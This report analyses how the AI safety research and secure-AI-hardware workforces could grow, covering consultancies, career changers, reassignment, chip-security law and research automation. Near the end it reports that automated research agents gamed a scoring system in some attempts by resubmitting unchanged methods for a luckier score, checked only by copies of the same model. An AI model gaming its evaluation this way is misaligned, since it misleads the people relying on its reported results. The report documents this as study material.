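An organisation that can't recruit enough researchers could pay another company for its employees' time. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many people at IT consultancies could do machine-learning research. Coefficient Giving paid for the study.

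Schons and colleagues searched business databases, the web and the affiliations listed on research papers. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that appeared to offer machine-learning services. These organisations had about 3.27 million employees, most of whom did not work on machine learning. Their median estimate was that 1,121 of the employees were capable machine-learning researchers, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165.

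| Size of company | Companies | Estimated researchers (80% interval) | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 employees | 284 | 166 (28–420) | 2.6% |
| 100 to 999 | 76 | 398 (134–823) | 1.7% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 23 | 154 (32–446) | 0.2% |
| 10,000 or more | 20 | 401 (57–1,474) | Under 0.05% |

#### Finding 1,121 people among 3.27 million

Schons and colleagues identified researchers by using keyword filters and language models to classify LinkedIn CVs. They checked these methods against 585 CVs that two people had rated by hand. The final method recognised 79% of the people whom the reviewers considered qualified (its sensitivity) and rejected 92.6% of the others (its specificity).

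That specificity would be respectable for a small group of applicants, but it is a serious problem when almost nobody in the group qualifies. Applied to every employee, the method would wrongly select about

3,269,000 × (1 − 0.926) ≈ 242,000 people

If 1,121 employees were capable researchers, it would select about 886 of them, but they would make up fewer than 1 in 250 of the people it selected.

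Schons and colleagues therefore combined the results in a statistical model instead of simply counting the selected CVs. The model starts with a prior, an assumption about how common such researchers are before anyone looks at the CVs. A positive result multiplies the odds that an employee is qualified by 0.79 / 0.074, or about 10.7. If the prior is 1 in 3,000, a positive result raises the chance to only about 1 in 280. The model thus discounts nearly all the false positives, and it repeats the calculation on resampled data to produce a range.

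The corrected estimate depends heavily on the prior. Changing the specificity by 0.001 would add or remove about 3,300 false positives, nearly three times that estimate. A sample of 585 CVs can't measure specificity that precisely. Even if all 585 had belonged to unqualified people, the standard error would be about 0.01, equivalent to more than 30,000 employees.

Schons and colleagues also tried the method on companies outside the sample. For Anthropic, they estimated 9 researchers among 2,000 employees, with a range of 1 to 26. They call this estimate implausibly low, and McAleese counted 40 people in Anthropic's safety work alone. Schons and colleagues used a prior suited to consultancies, and for Anthropic they had only keyword searches, without a language model's assessment of each CV.

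The same lack of data affects the largest consultancies, because the CVs collected for the language models included none from companies with more than 50,000 employees. The estimate of 401 researchers at companies with 10,000 or more employees is therefore the least reliable. The figures for medium-sized companies are more reliable because those companies had only about 23,000 employees in total, so the same error rate would produce about 1,700 false positives to correct for instead of hundreds of thousands. A funder looking for researchers would do well to start with medium-sized companies.

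Other errors would make the total too low. The search was in English, workers in some countries rarely use LinkedIn, and the definition may have excluded good engineers who run machine-learning systems without doing research.

#### The three-day trial

Schons and colleagues also tested some companies directly. They approached 97, more than half of which were not among the 403 consultancies in the main sample. Of the 20 that applied, 12 withdrew or were rejected, and eight took a three-day trial in July and August 2025.

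The task was a realistic piece of safety engineering. Each company received software for "unlearning", which makes a model forget chosen information, and had to extend it so that the model forgot the information in several stages. It also had to fit the new version into an existing set of tests, send daily updates and write up the results. Three companies scored above 90% and received a recommendation for technical AI safety work. Two received a conditional recommendation, and three received none. (AI agents given the same task all scored too low for a recommendation.)

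This is better evidence than the CVs, because the companies had to do the work. But there were only eight companies, and they were not a random sample, since they had chosen to apply and passed an initial selection. Even if they had been random, a 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate, including conditional passes, would run from about 25% to 91%. Schons and colleagues also had no comparison group of academics or safety researchers, so it is unclear how an ordinary safety team would have scored.

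Two of the companies did the trial for free, and the rest charged $45 to $350 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, that would be $90,000 to $700,000 for each full-time worker. The cheaper companies would cost far less than a METR researcher, but the published results don't show whether those companies passed.

Even the best consultancies wanted someone outside the company, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the goals and take responsibility for the direction of the research. Contracting with them is therefore limited by the same shortage of supervisors as hiring junior researchers. It might take less of a supervisor's time, because a consultancy can manage its own staff, but the study didn't measure this. Smaller consultancies also had little spare capacity, and larger ones wanted contracts above a minimum size.

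The exact number of researchers may matter less than these practical limits. If 20 senior researchers each directed five consultants, the field would gain 100 FTEs, about a sixth of McAleese's 2025 count. That is less than half of the 252 researchers at the bottom of the study's range, so the field would probably run out of research leads before it ran out of consultants.

### People who change career

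Other people want to leave their profession and join AI safety permanently. In 2026, 18 experienced professionals who were trying to do so described their efforts in interviews. Seven leaders of organisations and recruitment specialists were also interviewed. The professionals had worked for an average of about 15 years, and some for more than 30, in fields such as technology, law, government, health care and communications.

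Many of the experienced applicants found the hiring process slow and hard to understand. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including a work trial and two tests that took eight hours in total. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know what the candidate had already submitted. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to change fields while supporting families.

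Nine applicants also said they didn't know which qualifications or experience mattered to employers, and three organisations said they found it hard to judge credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that favoured candidates who had attended the right events or knew the community's vocabulary. Someone who has run a large team for ten years may do badly on such questions and still be good at the job.

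A public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, responded to the interviews with a similar account. Several people had told the worker that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, but public-health staff often have to act on new problems with too little information.

Employers also find it hard to assess applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. Spending five minutes on each would take about 56 hours, so recruiters have a strong incentive to look for familiar names and programmes. Candidates also use AI to tailor their CVs, and one recruiter met applicants who could not discuss the experience they had listed. Another organisation found that people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less relevant background did very well.

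These interviews are useful for identifying obstacles but not for measuring how common they are. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, which probably attracted more people who were having trouble than people who had changed career easily. Many of the interviewees also wanted jobs in policy, communications or operations, so their experience is weaker evidence of how an experienced engineer would fare in technical research.

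There is less evidence on what helps people switch fields. Work trials seem promising because they let people without the usual credentials show what they can do. METR's *Careers* describes a process that may include take-home tests and about two days of work in the office. METR generally pays for both and reimburses travel. A candidate could do this during a holiday without quitting their current job.

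Interviewees also suggested improvements such as standard job titles, clearer feedback and a quick offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement. One organisation already gives rejected applicants feedback based on the stage they reached. Quick offers would save time but could lead to more hiring mistakes, which are especially harmful to organisations with few supervisors. They make more sense for an operations post, where a manager can judge competence fairly quickly, than for a research lead.

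### Programmes for senior people

Most fellowships suit people at the start of their careers. Someone who earns $250,000 a year and takes ten weeks off for the autumn MATS programme would lose about $48,000 in salary and receive about $11,500 for living expenses, plus housing and meals. She might also have to resign, with no guarantee of a safety job afterwards.

A fellowship for senior people, such as M3 for security professionals, therefore needs different terms. It could run part-time, pay close to a normal salary, or arrange for employers to interview participants before they leave their old jobs. It should also teach different things. An engineer who has spent 15 years defending networks doesn't need to prove she can manage a project, but may need to learn how models are trained and which safety problems remain unsolved. She would also benefit from working with someone whose recommendation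 employers trust.

Such a programme could be valuable even if it were small. If ten graduates became supervisors and each took on three juniors, the field would gain the ten graduates and places for 30 juniors, whereas training ten more juniors would create no extra places. But people who are senior in another profession don't necessarily have good judgement about AI research, and somebody with 15 years' experience could still need a few years before leading it. The best measure of success would be how many participants are supervising safety work two or three years later, compared with similar applicants who didn't get a place.

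### Reassigning a developer's own staff

Frontier developers can avoid recruitment by moving people they already employ. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, more than four times METR's entire staff. The engineers already had accounts and knew the company's software and managers, so Anthropic could move them far faster than an outside organisation could hire 150 people.

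The lasting addition was much smaller because the move was temporary. If all 150 had stayed for three months, they would have done about as much work as 38 full-time staff do in a year. They also worked mostly on infrastructure, and a company can't turn most product engineers into alignment researchers in three months.

Reassignment doesn't require new salaries, but Anthropic had to accept less product work. When it moved more technical staff that November, it also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company under more commercial pressure might return people to their old jobs too early. Reassigned staff are also still company employees, so they can't replace independent evaluators such as METR, however good their work is.

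### Short-term government service

Governments may need many experts for a few months, for instance to investigate a serious AI incident. In the United States, a special government employee can serve for up to 130 days in any 365-day period without giving up an outside job. That is about half a working year, so 100 people serving the maximum would supply around 50 FTEs. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. It doesn't cover employees of ordinary companies.

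Low federal pay is one obstacle. The normal scale stops at around $200,000, less than half of METR's highest advertised salary. The pay cut is easier to accept on a short posting, and a university can keep paying part of the salary of an employee it lends to the government. Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. Federal officials generally can't work on matters that affect their own investments, so an engineer with shares in a frontier developer might have to sell them or avoid work involving the company she understands best.

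Security clearances can take many months, which is too long for an emergency programme. The government could avoid much of this delay by choosing people in advance, clearing them and holding regular exercises, as it does with military reservists. It would have to keep updating the list, because people change jobs and their technical knowledge goes out of date. Experts may also worry about politics after the White House removed Collin Burns as director of CAISI within four days.

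Britain's AISI is some evidence that governments can recruit experienced people when they have enough money. But it built its team over several years, so it is a better model for a permanent institute than for a sudden expansion.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Speed | Cost | Likely scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pay at a nonprofit | Months for each hire | $250,000 to $503,000 in base salary at METR | METR added 15 people in a little over two years | Good for METR, but it is one employer |
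| Consultancies | Probably weeks to months | $90,000 to $700,000 per full-time worker | Perhaps 100 people, depending on research leads | One uncertain estimate and a trial of eight companies |
| Individual career changes | Up to eight months for one application | Largely unpaid time for applicants | Many applicants, but an unknown number who are suitable | Interviews with 25 people, mostly self-selected |
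| Programmes for senior people | Months, then time to find a job | A stipend or salary, plus a mentor's time | Small at first | Little evidence on how many go on to supervise |
| Reassignment within a developer | Weeks | Delayed product work | About 150 people at Anthropic, temporarily | Strong that it can happen, weak on results |
| Short-term government service | Weeks with clearance, many months without | Lower pay and possible sale of shares | Dozens of FTEs from a reserve of 100 | Clear legal limits, little evidence from AI emergencies |

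A developer with an urgent security problem should reassign its own engineers first. Independent organisations can't do that, and for them consultancies deserve a larger trial. The trial should last a couple of months instead of three days and record how many hours the outside research lead spends on each team. Reviewers could score the consultants' work alongside that of new fellows and established safety researchers, without knowing who produced each piece.

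## How could the secure-hardware workforce be expanded?

Most of the quick ways to add AI safety researchers would do little to expand the secure-hardware workforce. A ten-week fellowship is long enough for a good programmer to learn to run experiments on language models, but not to learn chip design. For the next several years, growth will have to come mainly from engineers who already build or attack secure devices and have some reason to switch to AI chips.

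### Why training takes so long

A chip designer in the United States normally needs a four-year degree, and hardware-security researchers often spend another five or six years on a doctorate. They then learn on the job, where a new chip can take two or three years to go from specification to product. An engineer may need most of a decade to see three designs through, while a language-model researcher might finish three experiments in a week.

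Mistakes also cost much more in hardware than in software. A designer who finds a flaw in a finished chip has to pay for new masks (the patterns that print circuits onto silicon) and wait months for new chips, while a programmer can fix a bug the same day. International Business Strategies, a consultancy, has put the cost of designing a chip on a 5-nanometre process, close to what current AI accelerators use, at about $540 million. Beginners can't afford that, so they practise on older processes or on reprogrammable chips called FPGAs, which can imitate a circuit without any fabrication.

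Chip vendors keep much of the relevant knowledge to themselves. They hold the keys that sign their firmware, and they usually share detailed documentation only under confidentiality agreements. Outsiders may have to attack a security feature to find out how it works.

Nationality rules narrow the pool further. An American security clearance generally requires citizenship, and an engineer who shows controlled chip technology to a foreign colleague may need an export licence, even if both work in the United States. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, compared with 11% of the bachelor's degrees, counting software as well as hardware. A programme open only to people with clearances would therefore turn away many of the most specialised graduates. It would also suit international verification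 badly, because a rival state has little reason to trust a device designed only by cleared Americans.

### Public research programmes and contests

Governments have drawn specialists to neglected security problems before, either by paying for research or by holding open contests.

| Programme | Duration | Participants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES contest (NIST) | 1997–2001 | 15 candidate ciphers, from 12 countries | The encryption standard in most devices today |
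| Post-quantum contest (NIST) | 2016–2024 for the first standards | 82 submissions, of which 69 met the entry rules | Three standards meant to resist quantum computers |
| SSITH (DARPA) | 2017–2021 | University and company teams, then more than 580 outside testers | Prototype processors that block common software attacks |
| Digital Security by Design (UK) | From 2019 | Arm, universities and other companies | Morello, a prototype processor and development board |

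DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded teams at the University of Michigan, MIT and Lockheed Martin, among others, through its SSITH hardware-security program. In 2020 it invited freelance security researchers to attack the prototypes over three months. They spent more than 13,000 hours, or about six and a half person-years, and found ten valid flaws. Many people took part, but they spent only about 22 hours each on average. They also worked remotely, whereas testing a tamper-proof enclosure requires people who can physically attack it, for example with a drill.

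CHERI, one of the SSITH designs, has lasted much longer than the programme. It makes a processor check that each piece of code touches only the memory it has permission to use. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International started work on it in 2010 with DARPA funding. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, later built it into Morello. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, any flaw in such an architecture would be present in every chip that follows it and would probably be impossible to fix after sale. Researchers therefore had to check the design very rigorously. The British programme that funded Morello had £70 million of public money, and companies promised over £100 million more. Morello boards reached researchers in 2022, twelve years after work on CHERI began. Public funding can evidently get a chip company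 to build an outside design, but this took far longer than most AI forecasters think is available.

The contests run by NIST, the American standards institute, were much cheaper per participant because they offered no prize money. Cryptographers entered because the winner's work would become a world standard and because they could also make a reputation by breaking a rival's entry. In 2022, two researchers in Leuven broke SIKE, an entry that had survived years of scrutiny, in about an hour on a single processor core. The CHES conference on cryptographic hardware started in 1999, during the AES contest, but smart cards were spreading at the time and would have created interest anyway.

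A contest to attack AI hardware would cost more to enter than one to attack a cipher, which takes only a laptop, because entrants would need several enclosures to destroy. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described a proof of concept that would cost less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. A philanthropic funder could afford a hundred units, which would cost less than $500,000. Entrants could also compete on narrower problems without special hardware. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for proposals from Longview Philanthropy, suggested contests in which one side limits how fast data can leave a server and the other tries to smuggle model weights past the limit.

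The published results of all these programmes describe chips, standards and flaws, but not how many participants stayed in the field. The evidence that contests recruit people permanently is therefore mostly anecdotal.

### Open-source silicon as a training ground

OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, lets outsiders study and change the design of a real security chip, which vendors generally don't allow with commercial products. Google and lowRISC, a British nonprofit, launched it in 2019, and production of the chip began in 2025. A student can read the whole design, run it on an FPGA and submit a correction for professional engineers to review.

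The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open-source chip design, hosts Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed it and published the design. An engineer who has contributed to Caliptra will understand a part that may sit inside future accelerators, which is probably the closest someone can get to vendor experience without working for a vendor.

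Shared fabrication, in which an organiser puts many designs on one wafer and splits the cost, lets beginners have their own designs made into chips. Tiny Tapeout charges a few hundred dollars for a small tile on a shared chip. According to Crowd Supply, which sells places on wafer.space's runs, wafer.space charged about $7,000 for 1,000 chips in its first run in 2025 and had reached its fourth run by October 2026. The two groups also put open-source chips in the gift bags at a hobbyists' conference.

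wafer.space uses a 180-nanometre process, which was current around the year 2000. That is adequate for a small processor, a random number generator or a tamper sensor, but useless for an AI accelerator. Participants learn to test a design before they pay for it, which matters on any process, but they learn little about heat or very fast data links. These schemes are also fragile. Efabless, the company that had organised many of the earlier runs, ran out of money and closed in March 2025 while customers were still waiting for their chips.

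### Training under the chips acts

The American and European chips acts could enlarge the pool from which security teams recruit, but both focus mainly on factories. The American act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing and $200 million over five years for training through the National Science Foundation. In July 2024 Natcast, the nonprofit that was to run a national semiconductor research centre, announced another training programme, worth $250 million over ten years. The Commerce Department withdrew Natcast's funding in August 2025, before the programme had run long enough to train a chip designer.

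The European act took effect in September 2023. It pays for competence centres across the member states and for shared access to design software, which should help universities and small companies that can't afford the tools. The centres are too new to have produced experienced designers. Neither act set a target for security specialists, and engineers who qualify through either one can usually find work at ordinary chip companies too.

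### Grants for flexible guarantees

Philanthropists have directly funded some work on AI chips. The best documented funding round is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), which recommended $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG, the design that combines a guarantee processor with a secure enclosure. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and the investor Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

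| Recipient | Recommended grant |
|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects) | $1,342,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, $4.1 million pays for about 16 person-years and leaves nothing for equipment. Petrie and Aarne thought the whole design needed 50 to 90 person-years or more. The grants also did more to employ existing engineers than to train new ones, since the three companies received about three quarters of the money. The American universities received about $1 million, which would pay for ten student-years at $100,000 each, or two doctorates.

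Longview Philanthropy followed in spring 2025 with a plan to distribute $2 million to $10 million. It preferred devices that could be added to existing Nvidia chips or installed through a firmware update, and wanted them within one to five years. It also offered to pay for workshops, because specialists in hardware security, cryptography and machine learning rarely meet. Such workshops may be a cheap way to recruit. The idea had reached working security professionals by that summer, when a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) used flexHEG as an example of hardware that has to withstand an attacker with unlimited time.

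Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned Petrie and Aarne's 2025 study of the design. Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who wrote the 2024 interim report with two others, worked at ARIA.

### What became of the 2025 forecast

The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) predicted that "a consolidated R&D effort" could demonstrate "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. It rated the components between 2 and 6 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use). The goal was to bring them all to at least 7. Petrie and colleagues were more cautious in their interim report from the same month, writing that research and development would probably take several years.

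One team says on PL Network, a directory of technology projects, that it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. A device that works at a conference may not survive a determined attack, however. Other engineers have built a prototype that uses signal delays to check a chip's location. Dorsey (2026) mentions a demonstration of this method on Nvidia's H100 in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation.

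The complete device does not seem to exist yet. In *flexHEG*, a February 2025 talk, Dalrymple divided the problem into six smaller ones and said that some were not completely solved. He cited HACMS, a DARPA project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as a precedent for systems without exploitable bugs. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne still listed the device's main parts as future projects. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, a paper on monitoring data-centre traffic, listed tamper-proof enclosures and monitors inside chips under "proposed solutions".

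The forecast was wrong about the whole design, but its main condition, a consolidated effort run by a single organisation, was never met. The money went to separate recipients, whose awards were due by the end of December 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024). That left them a year. The result is better evidence of what $4 million in separate grants can achieve in 12 months than of whether the design is possible.

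### A dedicated research organisation

Ammann and Dalrymple have since proposed a longer, better-funded programme in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It would run for three years with about $30 million. It could follow DARPA's model, with several teams testing different approaches, or be a focused research organisation, a nonprofit that employs one team to reach a specific technical goal and then closes. They argue against spreading the money over unconnected academic grants, which they expect to produce slow work with little relevance to frontier chips.

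Their target is readiness level 5 or 6, meaning a prototype that works in realistic conditions. This is lower than the target in the 2024 memo, with twice the time to reach it, and is probably more realistic. The budget is also plausible. For 50 to 90 person-years of work, $30 million is about $330,000 to $600,000 per person-year, including equipment, although combining the parts would take extra work. At $400,000 per person-year, the programme would employ 25 people, a large addition to a field of a few dozen full-time equivalents outside the chip vendors.

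Longview Philanthropy considered giving such an organisation $2 million to $10 million to start, and hoped for working devices in two to three years. It sought founders with industry experience in hardware design, manufacturing and security. They can earn a lot at chip companies, and would have to leave permanent jobs for an organisation that intends to close. Recruiting two or three of them may be harder than raising the money.

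### Does chip-security law create jobs?

A law requiring security features could create steadier demand than grants do. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, passed a House committee 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

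The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. How many engineers this would employ depends on how companies are allowed to comply. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the draft would accept facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. A company that chose inspections would hire inspectors and lawyers.

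In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private technical discussions that of course they could track the chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

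On 30 November, days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips. A single frontier training cluster can be as large. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on each server sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service, and that the two newest generations of chips can also attest to their identity and configuration. Nvidia gave no deadline and didn't say exactly how it would verify location during an audit.

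The new jobs that Nvidia announced are in compliance. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes a chief compliance officer who will report to the chief executive, and Martin mentions a head for a new team that will test products and customers for national-security risks. A sales executive at one of Nvidia's partners told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia now faced another layer of compliance, which suggests more paperwork for resellers too. There is no public evidence that Nvidia also hired people to develop Fleet Intelligence, but it may have, because companies rarely announce ordinary engineering vacancies.

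Supporters of the bill haven't promised new engineering jobs either. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it would "protect American jobs and industry", according to Capitol Releases. Some demand might go to companies that don't make chips, such as GeoComply, which sells location checks. GeoComply argues for the bill in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper with ASF, and would presumably like to supply the checks.

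A stricter rule would expand the workforce more. If the Commerce Department accepted only location reports signed inside the chip, and required independent laboratories to attack each design before export, vendors and laboratories would need hardware-security engineers. They could hire only engineers who were already trained, so the department would have to announce the rule several years before it took effect to allow time to train more.

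### Independent teams or chip vendors?

Some funders want to build up independent secure-hardware teams, while others doubt that anyone except a chip vendor can do the work. Which group is right affects where new engineers should train and who should pay them.

The argument for vendors is mostly about access, since only Nvidia can put a new circuit in an Nvidia chip or sign its firmware. For example, according to Longview Philanthropy, the independent location prototype depended on the server's main processor being trustworthy, and one remedy would be to sign the reply inside Nvidia's hardware. Vendors can also reach customers quickly. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and had it on 100,000 chips by the end of 2026, whereas no independent flexHEG project is known to have equipped a data centre.

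But vendors have had the access for years without building much of this on their own initiative. Ammann and Dalrymple argue that no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives, because much of the benefit goes to the public. Nvidia made its software compulsory only when Congress was about to act, which supports their argument. Vendors also have little reason to publicise weaknesses in their own products. University researchers, not vendors, published the TEE.fail attack on protected server processors. A government that distrusts American companies is also unlikely to accept their word that a chip has no back door.

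Independent teams can avoid some of the access problem by working outside the chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that tap a data centre's network and keep signed hashes of the traffic. An inspector can later demand a random part of the underlying data and have a secure facility repeat the computation. Neither side needs to trust the other's chips. This work relies on network engineers and cryptographers, who are easier to find than chip designers. However, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, whose design also records traffic, does not address computers that the owner never declared.

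The history of CHERI suggests a way to divide the work. Academics developed the idea with public money, and Arm built the processor once the British government shared the cost. Ammann and Dalrymple would similarly involve chip designers from the start and hand the technology to industry at the end. Independent teams should therefore receive funding for prototypes, outside monitoring and attacks on finished products, while laws and large customers press vendors to change the chips.

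Independent teams will probably lose some of their engineers to vendors, which can pay more. That would be a serious setback for an organisation with ten staff, but it might help the field, since an engineer who has spent three years trying to break AI chips would be useful to a company that designs them.

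## How many people will be needed as AI does more of the research?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people AI safety needs. When McAleese published his 2025 headcount, he concluded from some earlier technical projects that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major problem. A commenter replied that this might be enough, but that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

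The commenter's reply is persuasive if the extra researchers turn out to be unnecessary but harmless. At $300,000 a year each, 1,000 surplus researchers would cost $300 million a year, which is little compared with the harm they are meant to prevent. The reply is less persuasive if some of them would make things worse, for instance by speeding up the development of dangerous systems.

The field is several years from having a few thousand technical researchers, and by then AI may be doing much of the work. McAleese counted 604 FTEs in September 2025. If the field grows 25% a year from that figure, it will reach 3,000 in late 2032. If he missed a third of the field and the true figure was 906, the same growth rate will bring it to 3,000 in early 2031.

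### Apollo and climate jobs

McAleese mentioned efforts ranging from the discovery of the law of gravitation, by one person, to the Apollo programme, with about 400,000. Somebody could find a precedent in that range for a workforce of almost any size. He also used ChatGPT with web search to estimate the size of the projects he thought most comparable, so those figures need checking. Because his list includes only successes, it can't show how often a few thousand people worked on a hard problem and failed.

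Most of the Apollo workforce did not do research. According to AP, the 400,000 included mechanics, divers, seamstresses and secretaries as well as engineers and scientists. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that contractors had 376,700 employees on the programme in 1965, while NASA had 36,000 staff by 1966. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* adds that the main contractors for the Saturn rocket and more than 250 subcontractors supplied millions of parts. People had to make and inspect every part. Safety research doesn't need a workforce like that, because a new way to train models not to deceive people can be copied at almost no cost.

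Apollo is more useful as evidence of how fast a workforce can grow. From 36,500 in 1960, the number of contractor employees grew by about 60% a year for five years. NASA's own staff grew by about 24% a year, which is similar to the growth rate of technical AI safety today. Contractor employment grew faster because the government paid companies that could already hire and manage engineers. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is to hire consultancies, but they still need somebody else to set the research direction.

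The comparison also suits secure hardware better than it suits safety research. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would take 50 to 90 person-years. Fitting one to every chip in a cluster of 100,000 would also take factory workers, installers and inspectors.

Another commenter compared the 1,100 people in McAleese's technical and non-technical counts with climate jobs. Britain had 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023, and renewable energy employed 16.2 million people worldwide. But those totals include people who make, install and maintain equipment, so a fairer comparison would be with climate scientists and the inventors of new energy technology, who are far fewer. The figures do show that a society can employ many people on a problem once there is something to build and funding to build it.

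### Research that a benchmark can score

Automation may affect the number of people needed more than these precedents suggest. The evidence goes out of date quickly. Schons and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 30% to 40% in the consultancy trial of mid-2025. In 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described agents that outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Wen and Qiu's team had more promising research directions than people to pursue them.

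*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, described it briefly and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). The agents shared their results on a forum and then tried again. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or to train on the benchmarks.

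The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model's score from 40% to 70%, for example, closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

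For all ten problems, the agents' best method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to larger models and, in nearly every case, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

#### The comparison with human researchers

As a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas in total on seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

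The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers submitted one version of each idea and could not revise it after seeing results. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but some of those ideas might have worked after a little trial and error. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues say they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

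In another experiment, more relevant to staffing, they started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well. Five agents, at about $4 an hour each, cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips that train the models, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the score covers only the ten problems Sonnet 5 was working on, and Anthropic's full training has many other aims.

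The agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, Chen and colleagues relied on Opus 4.8 to confirm cheating by other copies of Opus 4.8, which might share its blind spots.

### Research that nobody can score automatically

The same model did badly on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished submissions to the NeurIPS conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how a model that analyses tables could detect unfamiliar data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional chips for experiments and internet access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agents'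 version as if for a conference.

The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing hard to follow. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers with almost no help, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors.

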